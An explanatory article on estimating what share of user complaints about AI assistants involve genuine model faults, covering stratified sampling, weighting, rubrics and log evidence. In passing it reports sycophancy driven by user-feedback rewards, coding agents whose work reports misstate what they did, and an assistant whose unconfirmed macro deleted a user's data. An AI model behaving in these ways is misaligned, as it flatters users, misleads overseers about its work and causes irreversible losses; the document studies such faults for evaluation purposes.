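# Stratified expert re-review of sampled user complaints about AI assistants

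## What complaints are, and why a sample is reviewed again

Stratified expert re-review is a method for estimating how many complaints about an AI assistant concern conversations in which the model did something wrong. The developer groups the complaints by topic and severity and picks some from each group at random. Trained reviewers judge the conversations behind the sampled complaints against written rules, and the developer uses their judgements to estimate the results for the complaints nobody read. Survey statisticians have sampled households and farms in much the same way for most of a century.

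The method is meant to help developers work out whether a rise in complaints means the model has become worse. It may have, but the user base may also have grown, the dislike button may have moved somewhere easier to hit, servers may have cut replies off halfway, or a lower usage limit may have annoyed people who then disliked the last answer they got. A dislike can come from a *model fault*, which is a failing in the model's own behaviour, judged against a written standard. It can also come from a *product fault*, which is a failing in what surrounds the model, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to it), the servers, the limits or the price.

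### Kinds of complaint, and how rare the explicit ones are

A complaint here is any recorded expression of dissatisfaction with an assistant, whether a dislike, a filed report or an objection in the conversation. A dislike is a single click, usually with no reason given. A filed report often includes a category and a line of text. Objections in the conversation tend to be the most informative, but someone first has to recognise them as objections.

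Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used four kinds of objection from earlier research. The user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, says it is wrong and corrects it, or asks for something that was missing. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, searched whole conversations for feedback and found about 36% of the messages that human annotators had marked, and 61% of its flags were correct. Newer models would probably do better, but any machine-compiled list of chat complaints will miss some.

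The best public counts come from *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Tencent's Yuanbao team built from the logs of a large Chinese assistant. The team searched a sample of 40,000 sessions for six signs of dissatisfaction, using simple rules to find matches and then a language model to check them.

| Signal | How Hong and colleagues detected it | Count | Per 1,000 sessions |
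|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Close match in wording with the user's previous message | 10,337 | 258 |
| Rephrase | Close match in wording with the user's previous message | 4,773 | 119 |
| Skim | Next message within 30 seconds, and too soon for a reply of that length | 756 | 19 |
| Complain | Fixed phrases of dissatisfaction | 199 | 5 |
| Dismiss | Fixed phrases of dissatisfaction | 187 | 5 |
| Dislike | The button | 65 | 1.6 |

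There were about 159 repeated requests for every dislike. These were not all complaints, since people also repeat a request because the connection dropped or because they want a second version of a poem. The last three rows are the clear complaints, and they total 451 signals. All six rows total 16,317, about 36 times as many. A developer can therefore change the "number of complaints" by this much by changing the definition, without changing the model. The users in this sample had opted in to a research programme at one company, so the exact rates may not carry over to other assistants.

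Hong and colleagues say users rarely click because clicking does almost nothing for the task they came with. Consistent with this, participants in the research for *Feedback by Design* (2026) tended to withdraw from the conversation when an assistant drifted from their goal, rather than explain more precisely what had gone wrong.

Silence is therefore weak evidence that all went well. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024. It marked 62,557 of them as failures of some kind. In 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the sign was plain, and the rest were mixed. The 79% needs some discounting because most of the conversations had only one user message, which left the user no later turn in which to object.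 Among the longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign was lower but still 50%. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often check the answer themselves. Complaints probably over-represent subjects like that one and under-represent those where a wrong answer looks fine.

### Why the raw count misleads

A little algebra helps here. Let N be the number of conversations in a month, f the fraction that contain a model fault, a the chance that a user complains after a fault, and b the chance that a user complains when there was none. The expected number of complaints is then

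C = N × [f × a + (1 − f) × b]

The developer can see C and N. If C rises by more than growth in N explains, f might have risen, meaning the model has become worse. But a might equally have risen because users have become quicker to object, or b because a new limit has irritated them. The *faulty share*, meaning the share of complaints whose conversation contains a model fault, is f × a divided by the whole bracket. Reviewers can estimate that share by reading complaints, but they can't calculate f from it unless they also know a, the rate at which users complain after a fault.

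Suppose, as an invented example, that complaints rise from 80,000 one month to 100,000 the next, and that 30,000 in each month concern conversations with a model fault. The total has risen by a quarter and the faulty share has fallen from 37.5% to 30%, but the number of complaints about conversations with a model fault hasn't changed. The higher total could be mistaken for a sign that the model got worse, and the lower share for a sign that it improved.

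A lack of complaints can also mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

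The same kind of evidence then helped the update pass its final test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and completed the release on Friday 25 April. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and began a full rollback on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

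OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, so the episode doesn't show that the clicks alone caused the damage. In its longer account, OpenAI still maintained that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Even if that is true, the total number of thumbs-downs is a poor target, because a model can lower it by pleasing people as well as by being right.

In practice, users' satisfaction does not always match whether they got what they came for. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 students to report on their ChatGPT conversations over two weeks, rating each one and noting whether it had given them what they wanted. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, yet 23.1% of the tasks failed. The pilot was tiny and the students chose which conversations to report, so the disagreement between the two measures matters more than the exact percentages. In *CARE*, Jiang,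 Lei and colleagues (2026) describe training a customer-service model for food delivery at Meituan's Keeta. They chose not to use satisfaction as a training reward, even though they are ultimately judged on it, because most conversations never get a rating and the ratings that do arrive also reflect late couriers, the refund policy and the food.

A user's complaint can still contain something that the model would have missed. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that a model's revised answers were consistently better when it had the user's written critique than when it did not. Liu and colleagues found that training on the content of such critiques helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. The problem arises when a developer treats the number of complaints as a measurement of the model.

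### The procedure in outline

In the invented month, reviewers can afford to read 1,000 of the 100,000 complaints. The work goes in this order.

1. **Build the frame.** The frame is the list of complaints from which the developer will draw. Somebody has to decide which signals count, merge a dislike and a written objection about the same answer, and note what the list leaves out, such as conversations that users have deleted.
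2. **Assign strata.** A stratum is a group of complaints, defined before review by topic and severity, that the developer samples separately. The invented month has four.
3. **Draw the sample.** A computer picks complaints at random within each stratum. Staff don't choose the interesting ones.
4. **Gather the transcript and the logs.** The reviewer needs the whole conversation, the model version, the system prompt in force that day and any error messages. With the transcript alone, a reply that a server cut short can look exactly like one that the model left unfinished.
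5. **Review.** Each reviewer applies the rubric, the written rules for deciding whether a case shows a model fault, and gives a verdict: model fault, no model fault or cannot tell.
6. **Resolve disagreements.** Where two reviewers differ, a third person or a small panel of senior reviewers decides. The original verdicts stay on file, because the rate of disagreement is itself useful later.
7. **Weight the verdicts.** Each reviewed complaint counts for as many complaints as it represents in the frame.
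8. **Report a share with an interval.** The result is an estimate of the faulty share, with a range that shows how far chance in the draw could have moved it.

### From 1,000 verdicts to a share

The last two steps use three terms from survey sampling. The *population* is the full set of complaints the developer wants to know about, here all 100,000. In a *random sample*, complaints are selected by chance, and every complaint in the population has a known probability of selection greater than zero. The *weight* of a reviewed complaint is one divided by its probability of selection.

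Without the four strata, the 1,000 complaints would be a simple random sample, and each would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of selection and a weight of 100. If the reviewers found a model fault in 300 of them, the estimate would be 300 × 100 = 30,000 complaints involving a model fault, or 30% of all complaints.

Another lottery would have picked other complaints and given a slightly different answer, perhaps 29% or 31.5%. The *standard error* measures the typical size of that wobble. For a plain random sample of n complaints with an estimated share p, it is roughly

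√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145

or about 1.45 percentage points. The *95% confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here from 27.2% to 32.8%. If the developer repeated the whole draw many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the share that a reading of all 100,000 complaints would have given.

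The total number of complaints barely affects the width of the interval. A thousand verdicts drawn from a million complaints would give almost the same interval. To halve it, the developer needs four times as many verdicts. With 1,000 verdicts in each of two months, the faulty share has to move by about four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the change. The interval covers only sampling error, so if the reviewers are too lenient, it will be centered on the wrong number.

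Weights matter when strata have different sampling rates. Suppose reviewers read one in 10 complaints about dangerous advice and one in 200 complaints about tone. If they find one faulty complaint of each kind, the two together represent 10 + 200 = 210 faulty complaints in the population. An unweighted tally would count the two equally and make dangerous advice look like a larger share of the complaints than it is.

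### What the second reading adds

Most complaints that get any attention have already been handled once, by a support agent who answered the user and closed the ticket or by an automatic filter that sorted the complaint by keyword or score. This first step is meant to solve the user's immediate problem or send it to the right team. An agent who refunds a customer and tags the case "bad answer" may have done the job well without asking whether the model was at fault. The agent often can't see the logs, and the next agent may use the same tag differently.

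In a re-review, experts judge the sampled complaints again, using one rubric and fuller evidence. This works best if they can't see the first label, since people tend to favour a decision already made. The developer can then compare the first labels with the experts' verdicts to learn how far to trust the labels on the other 99,000 complaints.

Published examples cover parts of this. *Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for visitors to an Adobe conference. Guided by thumbs-down clicks and out-of-scope flags, subject experts reviewed 624 interactions in two rounds a day and found that 436 (69.9%) needed no further action. Those 436 include errors that the team had already fixed and questions that the assistant was never meant to answer, so the result doesn't mean that about 70% of flagged answers were fine. The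 queries also came from internal testers, and the team did not draw them at random, so the percentage can't be generalized to complaints from ordinary visitors.

The system at Keeta comes closer. Jiang and colleagues use an outside language model to screen the conversations that their own model handles and analyse the suspicious ones. These then go to an independent AI reviewer, which returns "bad", "expected" or "inconclusive". The judging model is never shown earlier quality labels or which model version wrote the replies. Low satisfaction can raise a conversation's suspicion score during screening, but it can't establish a strong case on its own. Conflicting conclusions go back for reconciliation. A further stage tries to trace each confirmed failure to the model, the written procedures, the tools, the infrastructure or the inspection itself, where feasible by replaying the case with one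 component changed.

This is most of the procedure above, except that AI reviewers replace people and the starting material is all conversations rather than complaints. The final number also differs, because Jiang and colleagues divide the confirmed failures by all the conversations in the window, including the many that never got past screening. They acknowledge that this gives a lower bound on the defect rate, not a calibrated estimate. For a calibrated estimate, they would need to know every conversation's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

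As of October 2026, no AI laboratory appears to have published a full programme in which people re-review a random sample of complaints and the laboratory reports the faulty share with an interval. Anthropic has published two investigations of why its users were complaining, but it was looking for causes, not estimating a share. Laboratories may well do such re-reviews internally.

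## What counts as a model fault

The faulty share depends on whether the model, a server or the user's own wording produced a useless answer, a distinction the user may not care about. Reviewers therefore need a definition of a model fault that they can apply to a real conversation.

A model's reply depends on its input, its settings and the servers that compute it. The input includes the system prompt, the conversation so far, any attached files and search results. The settings include how much the model reasons before it answers. A model fault is a failure in how the model handled the input it actually received, while running as its developer intended. If a missing file, a poor setting or a broken server explains the bad reply, the failure is a product fault.

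Many complaints have other causes. Imagine that six people ask an assistant for a pasta recipe and all of them press dislike.

| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| Model fault | The recipe gives raw chicken two minutes in the pan |
| Product fault | A server error cuts the recipe off at step three |
| User error | The user reads teaspoons of salt as tablespoons |
| Unclear request | The user asks for "enough for everyone" and doesn't say how many are coming |
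| Personal taste | The user finds the introduction too cheerful |
| Outside cause | The shop has run out of cream |

Real complaints often have more than one cause. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, in 49.7% of them. They attributed that friction to the user in 19.4% of cases, to the model in 38.6% and to both in 42.0%. When both contributed, it was typically because a vague request led the model to misread what the user wanted.

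The exact shares may be unreliable because the researchers checked each type of label against only ten conversations and rewrote the instructions until the model got those ten right. The three shares also add up to 100%, which leaves no share for problems caused by a server or a setting. But if shared causes are anywhere near that common, a review form that allows only one cause will force reviewers to make many arbitrary choices.

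### Three standards for the rubric

The narrowest standard is the developer's own published rules for how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Under this standard a reviewer has to name the rule the model broke, so colleagues and outsiders can check the reasoning. A developer also can't easily object to being held to its own rules.

The company under review writes the rules and can revise them, which could lower the faulty share without any change in the model. The rules also have gaps, and some are vague. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes an assistant that kept asking for eight turns whether the user wanted the obvious next step, when it could have taken it. Sheahan calls this borderline non-compliance with a rule against uninformative or redundant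 text, and another reader could have judged it either compliant or non-compliant.

Under a broader standard, reviewers compare the reply with what a competent assistant would have done in the same position. Courts judge doctors in roughly this way. The standard covers situations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, and a model can meet it without being perfect. But reviewers have to imagine the competent assistant, and a cardiologist and a copy editor will imagine different ones. Their expectations are also likely to rise as models improve, so a reply that passes one year could fail the next.

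This standard needs a limit, because even a competent assistant can't use information that it doesn't have and can't get. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) sets one for its tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It counts only avoidable failures, and excludes cases where information was unavailable, the user deliberately broke the task, or the test was flawed. For example, it counts a failure when an agent accepts a user's vague description of a device instead of checking it with an available diagnostic tool.

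The third standard is whether the reply met the user's reasonable expectation. This standard is the closest to what the complaint is about, and it holds developers to what they advertise. If a developer advertises an app as helping with spreadsheets, users shouldn't need to know which spreadsheets it can't handle.

But expectations also come from the interface, other products and films, none of which the model controls. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a participant asked an agent for a slide deck about bats and got a series of photographs with very little text. The participant felt the agent had mistaken them for an expert on bats. Most people would probably expect some text in a slide deck, but how much depends on who is presenting, and the agent may not have had that information.

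An invented complaint shows how far the standards can diverge. The developer's rules require the model to admit uncertainty but don't cover when it should search the web. On a Saturday evening, a user asks when the first train to the airport leaves the next day. The assistant has a search tool but answers from memory that the first train usually leaves at 5:40, and advises the user to check before travelling. Engineering work closes the line that Sunday, and the user misses a flight and files a complaint.

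The verdict under the published rules is no model fault, because the assistant admitted that the time might be wrong. The verdict under the competent-assistant standard is model fault, because a competent assistant would have taken a few seconds to look up the timetable. The reviewer cannot tell under the reasonable-expectation standard, because nobody kept a record of what the user saw. The user had good reason to rely on the answer if the app advertised live travel information, but perhaps not if its opening screen warned that answers might be out of date.

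The competent-assistant standard is probably the best main test for estimating the share of complaints that involve a model fault. A clear breach of the published rules can also count as a model fault, even where reviewers disagree about competence. Users' expectations are worth recording separately, because unmet ones often point to problems with the advertising or the interface. Refusals need their own label, because when a user complains about a refusal that the rules required, the complaint is about the developer's policy, and making the model follow the rules better won't fix it.

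### Serving bugs, a default setting and a line in a prompt

In August 2025, Claude users began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the model. The first sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer conversations. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third was in the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for its chips, and could remove the most probable token from consideration.

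None of these was a model fault, since the same models on healthy servers would not have had the problem. But a Thai word in the middle of an English sentence looks very much like a model fault, and a reviewer with only the transcript might well record it as one.

The complaints from spring 2026 are harder to classify. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced them to three changes in its coding tool Claude Code and in two related products.

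| Change | In force in 2026 | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users said the tool felt less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| System-prompt line limiting the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

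Anthropic says that its API, which other companies' software uses to access the models directly, was unaffected. This suggests that the fault was in the systems around the models rather than in the models themselves.

Anthropic lowered the effort setting from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long on high that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was much faster on medium and only slightly less intelligent. Anthropic later called this the wrong tradeoff. The setting was a product fault, but not every failure that month can be blamed on it. If a model claims to have run tests that it never ran, that is a model fault even on medium effort.

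The deletion bug is a clearer case. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each change. Once the bug had deleted that record, repeating a step might have been reasonable given what was left. Anthropic believes the bug also used up people's usage limits faster, so one product fault could produce two seemingly unrelated complaints.

The system-prompt line is the hardest of the three to classify. Anthropic added it because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordier than its predecessor. It told the model to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final response, unless the task required more. "Product fault" is the more useful verdict because Anthropic gave the instruction and could remove the problem by deleting it, though a strict reviewer could argue that a competent model should be able to write briefly without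 writing worse code. The wordiness that led to the instruction is better treated as a trait of the model.

These distinctions matter much more to the people who train the model than to a user with broken code, who is owed the same apology either way. Without them, a team might train on thousands of conversations in which the software had deleted the model's reasoning, trying to fix forgetfulness the model didn't have. People outside the company need to know about both kinds of fault, because a developer could truthfully report few model faults in a month when its servers had spoiled many answers. The developer should therefore publish the share of product faults next to the faulty share.

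### The deleted rows and the gift card

Sheahan's post also describes two cases where everything around the model seems to have worked. OpenAI's AI judges found them by looking for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, which were roughly twice as likely to contain a Model Spec violation.

In one complaint, a user had asked for an Excel macro to delete data under certain conditions. The request left it unclear whether the macro should delete cells in particular columns or whole rows. The assistant chose whole rows and supplied code with no confirmation step or backup. The user ran it and reported, with surprise and annoyance, that it had deleted all of their data.

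Sheahan classes this as a minor violation of the rule that the model should state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Even if the violation was minor, the user's loss probably wasn't, so a rubric should record the two separately. Guessing was clearly a fault under the competent-assistant standard, because asking would have taken one message and the user could lose the whole file if the guess was wrong. Guessing would have been fine if the user had asked for a macro to colour the rows yellow.

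The user could have written more clearly and kept a copy. A reviewer should record the unclear request as a contributing cause but still count the model fault, because the assistant should have dealt with the ambiguity in the message.

In the other case, a user asked the assistant to rewrite messages that pleaded with someone for a gift card. Asking for gift cards in an intimate exchange is a common pattern in romance scams. The assistant had earlier cautioned the user against asking for money, but it wrote a polished version anyway. The AI judge had flagged the conversation because the messages mentioned the user's distress, and Sheahan calls the catch fortunate.

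She thinks this was probably not a Model Spec violation, though that depends on whether the user had expressed an intent to scam. If the user went on to deceive someone with the text, OpenAI would treat it as human misuse under its Usage Policies. There is also no fault under the reasonable-expectation standard, since the user got exactly what they asked for. The result under the competent-assistant standard is unclear. People do sometimes ask a partner for money honestly, and an assistant can warn someone and then respect their choice. But an assistant that has recognised the danger should have a reason before it makes the plea more persuasive. "Cannot tell" is a defensible verdict unless the rest of the conversation settles it.

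If anyone was harmed, it was the person who received the messages, who cannot use the dislike button. A standard based on the user's expectations will miss this kind of harm, and a sample of user complaints usually will too.

### Separating faults from tastes

Complaints about style and preference are common enough that reviewers need a rule for them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed one in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* because they wanted to improve answers for everybody and found that some feedback was purely personal. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan.

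A language model first extracted the negative feedback from real conversations. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, then classified each piece by whether it would help improve the answer for another user who asked the same question. Feedback was relevant if it identified a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety problem or missing crucial information. It was irrelevant if it was purely subjective, such as a request for a shorter answer, or if it depended on that user's circumstances and might make the answer worse for others. Gemini 3 Flash classified 47.9% of the feedback as relevant.

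A human annotator then checked 165 of these verdicts and marked 86.1% correct, 7.3% incorrect and 6.7% outside the annotator's knowledge. Without that last group, about 92% were marked correct. That is encouraging for a first sort, but the annotator could see the model's verdict and reasoning before deciding, which may have made agreement more likely.

The 47.9% does not estimate the share of complaints in which the model was at fault. Suppose the user in the pasta example had saved "I am vegan" in the assistant's preferences a month earlier. The feedback would still apply only to that user, but a model that received the preference and suggested bacon would be at fault. Conversely, a complaint that the last three steps are missing would be relevant to everyone, but a server may have cut them off. A rubric for model fault should therefore check whether the user had already made the preference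 known and whether it reached the model, and count ignoring it as a fault if both are true.

### What a transcript cannot show

A transcript contains the words the user and the assistant exchanged, so it often leaves out the reason for the complaint. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) sorted 621 cases of dissatisfaction with voice assistants and found slow responses in 23.0% and audio glitches in 11.0%, both of which it classed as infrastructure problems. A transcript of those conversations would normally show neither.

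Users can't always explain what went wrong. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, 14 of 31 participants ran into at least one operational error. Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, generally froze without an error message, and many participants blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. A complaint is good evidence that something annoyed the user but weaker evidence of the cause.

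The developer's logs can fill many of the gaps.

| What the reviewer needs to know | The record that helps |
|---|---|
| Did the user see everything the model wrote? | The model's raw output, the reason it stopped and any display errors |
| What was the model working from? | The exact input, including the system prompt, files, saved preferences and whatever remained of the conversation |
| Which model ran, and how? | Model version, reasoning effort and other settings |
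| Did its tools work? | Each tool call, with its result, error code or timeout |
| Was the server healthy? | Server group, software version and known incidents |
| Did something else annoy the user? | Response time, usage limits reached and recent changes in price or interface |

The exact input is probably the most useful of these. During the deletion bug of spring 2026, the assistant would have looked forgetful in the transcript, and only the input would have shown that its reasoning was missing. The tool records are the next most useful. *TRACE* (2026), a system for diagnosing failures in AI agents, treats database errors, API errors and timeouts as strong signs of dissatisfaction and sends those sessions for root-cause analysis. That makes sense for finding bugs, but in a complaint review a timeout is only evidence about a complaint. Adding every timeout to the sampling frame would fill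 it with product faults that no user had mentioned.

Even with logs, reviewers can't settle every case. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied problems that people had reported when running open models on their own computers. After an initial screening, they read 1,180 reports in full, along with the logs, screenshots and discussions with the software's maintainers. They confirmed a failure in 705 and dropped the other 40%. They traced 45.7% of the confirmed failures to the software environment and 25.4% to the user's configuration. These shares are little guide to complaints about a hosted assistant, where the developer manages the servers, but reviewers of those complaints may also be unable to confirm many of them.

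A developer can also rerun the request to see whether the failure recurs. If the corrected system gives a good answer every time, the old system probably caused the failure. A single good answer is weaker evidence, because both a model's answers and a bug's effects can vary between attempts. The compiler bug of 2025 appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether engineers had enabled debugging tools. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

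The logs won't contain information that was never in the system, such as what the user was trying to achieve or whether the code worked once they had copied it elsewhere. Less experienced users also leave fewer clues. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had language models label about 21,000 conversations by the user's skill with AI and by whether anything had failed. Among the least skilled users, 85.6% of failed conversations showed no overt sign of the failure, compared with 22.1% among the most skilled. A reviewer will often find it easier to confirm a fault when an experienced user has argued with the model about it, so complaints from beginners may be more likely to receive a "cannot tell" verdict.

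Privacy also limits what reviewers can see. During the 2025 investigation, Anthropic's privacy controls restricted engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints with the conversation attached are easier to review, but developers still have to decide how long to keep the matching logs.

### What investigators learned from cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Drivers report that their car sped up by itself and that the brakes did nothing. Sometimes the car has a defect, but often the driver has mistaken the accelerator for the brake.

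In 2010, NHTSA inspected 58 Toyotas whose drivers had reported unintended acceleration. According to NHTSA, the inspectors mainly wanted to read the event data recorders, which store pedal and speed data from the moments before a crash. They also examined the car and, where possible, the scene. Automotive Fleet reported that 35 recorders showed no braking at the time of the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota data recorders reveal no new causes of sudden acceleration* (2010) breaks down the other 23: fourteen showed at least partial braking, one suggested a trapped pedal, one showed both pedals pressed, and seven had no usable data about the crash.

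So the recorder data contradicted many of the drivers' accounts, but not all of them. NHTSA had also tested the recorders on three Toyotas and found that the recorded pedal positions and speed were accurate in all 28 events. A developer should likewise test its own logs before using them to overrule a user.

Drivers and investigators may both cite the recorder as evidence. One man asked NHTSA to investigate Toyota Corollas after his wife's crash, and claimed that the recorder supported her account that she had braked. Investigators examined other complaints for his petition, and in one they concluded from the recorder that a driver who believed she was braking hard had never touched the brake.

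Findings need equally careful wording when data are missing. After reviewing complaints about Teslas, NHTSA blamed wrong-pedal errors for the crashes "in every instance in which event data was available" (quoted in CleanTechnica's *NHTSA*, 2021). This finding covers only the crashes with data, so it should not be extended to all 246 complaints in NHTSA's summary, of which 232 came from the petitioner and 14 were added by the agency.

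A complaint attributed to "user error" may still be partly the product's fault. The National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* recounts that in the 1980s the Audi 5000 attracted 556 complaints per 100,000 cars, compared with 28 across all makes and models. Investigators concluded that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal, but they still had to explain why this happened so much more often in an Audi. Publicity accounted for some of the complaints. The investigators also suspected the unusual pedal and seat layout, many drivers' unfamiliarity with the car, and a faulty part that made the engine surge and may have startled drivers.

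Later, many manufacturers fitted a device that stops a driver from shifting out of park without pressing the brake. Reports of unintended acceleration in car parks and driveways fell substantially. The drivers had made mistakes that a change in design could often prevent.

If thousands of users misread the same button in an assistant's interface, each case looks like user error, but together they suggest a product fault. Such a pattern doesn't always mean the product is at fault, though. NHTSA rejected a petition which claimed that the layout of Tesla's controls encouraged wrong-pedal errors, because the agency found no sign of a safety defect. A reviewer who sees one complaint at a time can't tell whether the product is at fault, but can record the user's mistake in enough detail for somebody else to notice a pattern.

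NHTSA also closed a case on complaints about Toyota's Tacoma trucks after interviewing the petitioner and more than 60 other drivers and testing their vehicles. It found no evidence of a defect and, as the National Academies note, could not identify a likely cause.

A recorder can show whether a driver pressed the brake, which may be all an investigator needs to know. But even with logs of what an assistant's model received and wrote, a person still has to judge whether the reply was good enough.

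### A sequence for reaching a verdict

The following order of questions allows for shared causes and stops reviewers from blaming the model by default.

1. Reconstruct the input and check that the system ran normally. If a product fault fully explains the bad reply, the verdict is no model fault. If it explains only part of it, carry on. If the necessary logs are missing and a product fault is a serious possibility, the verdict is "cannot tell".
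2. Compare the reply with the request, with the facts as they stood that day and with the published rules. If it falls short of none of them, the verdict is no model fault, even if the user disliked the style or wanted something they had never mentioned.
3. If the reply does fall short, ask whether a competent assistant with the same input, tools and settings would have avoided the failing. If so, the verdict is model fault. A clear breach of the published rules also counts.
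4. Where the user was unclear or mistaken, ask whether the model could have noticed and what a wrong guess would cost. The greater the possible damage, the stronger the case that it should have asked first.
5. Record every cause that contributed, whatever the verdict. The spreadsheet case becomes a model fault with an unclear request as a contributing cause.
6. For each "cannot tell", record the reason. Engineers can fix a missing log and a specialist can judge a medical answer, but a gap in the rubric means that someone has to write another rule.

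The "cannot tell" cases also have to appear in the result. In the invented month, reviewers found a model fault in 300 of the 1,000 sampled complaints. If another 80 were "cannot tell", the true share in the sample could be from 30% to 38%. Excluding those 80 gives 300 out of 920, or 32.6%, but this assumes that the undecided cases resemble the decided ones. They may not, especially if the same server failures that caused the bad answers also destroyed the logs.

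## Whether the fault caused the complaint

A verdict of model fault means the assistant made an error in the conversation, but that error may not be why the user complained. Suppose an assistant gets a date wrong in a history answer and the user doesn't notice. Ten minutes later, the user reaches the app's message limit and clicks "dislike" on the last answer. A careful reviewer finds the wrong date and correctly records a model fault, but the user would have complained even if the date had been right.

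That complaint counts toward the faulty share because its conversation contains a model fault, but it doesn't count toward the *attributable share*, which is the share of complaints that users would not have made if the model had committed no fault. Reviewers measure the faulty share, though developers often want the attributable share so they can estimate how many complaints a better model could prevent.

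It is easy to slide from one to the other. Written out, the inference goes like this:

1. Reviewers found a model fault in 40% of the sampled complaints.
2. The sample was random and the reviewers were right, so about 40% of all complaints concern a conversation with a model fault.
3. Whenever a conversation contains a fault, the fault is why the user complained.
4. Therefore the model caused about 40% of complaints.

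Good sampling and careful review can support the first two steps, but a review of complaints doesn't support the assumption that the fault is why the user complained. If 40% of the conversations nobody complained about also contained a fault, the same share as among those with complaints, users would be complaining just as often after faultless conversations as after faulty ones. Fixing every fault would then not change the number of complaints, unless some other difference between the conversations is hiding an effect.

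### Faults that nobody complains about

Fault rates that high do occur in some products. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports by coding agents on their own work, from sessions drawn at random rather than chosen because someone had complained. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the session's records or went beyond what they supported. In another case from the same collection of logs, an agent added four tasks to a list of six and reported a total of 14.

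Yang and colleagues don't offer the 37.24% as an estimate for the whole collection, and some of the sampled sessions probably contained objections. But a misleading report is only one kind of fault, so the share of sessions with any fault may well be higher. If 37% of the conversations without complaints contained a fault, finding faults in 40% of the conversations with complaints would be very weak evidence that the faults caused the complaints.

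The rate may be even higher for older chatbots. In Potts and Sudhof's study of invisible failures, 86,811 of the 100,000 ChatGPT conversations showed no overt sign of a failure, but about 57% of those contained a failure anyway. Often the user had no reason to object, because the assistant had given a confident wrong answer or a plausible answer to a different question.

The labels deserve some caution. Three language models tagged each turn with signals such as a factual error or a correction by the user, and Claude Opus 4.6 then used only the tags to label the conversation as failed or not. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the labels when they worked from the tags and 86% when they worked from the transcripts, but two models can agree and both be wrong. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves with the goal unresolved. Satisfied users also tend to leave without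 saying anything, so some walkaways may not have been failures.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests again. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, so a fault rate from an old dataset is a poor estimate for a newer model. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user was there to react to the new answers.

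Silent failures also prevent a complaint review from estimating the model's overall fault rate. In a month with 40,000 complaints about faulty conversations, there were 400,000 faulty conversations if users complain about one in 10, but 4 million if they complain about one in 100.

### The comparison sample

The remedy is to draw a second random sample from conversations in the same period that nobody complained about. The same reviewers judge both samples under the same rubric, ideally without knowing which conversations drew a complaint. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design. They compare how common an earlier exposure was among people with a disease and people without it. Here the complaint corresponds to the disease and the model fault to the exposure.

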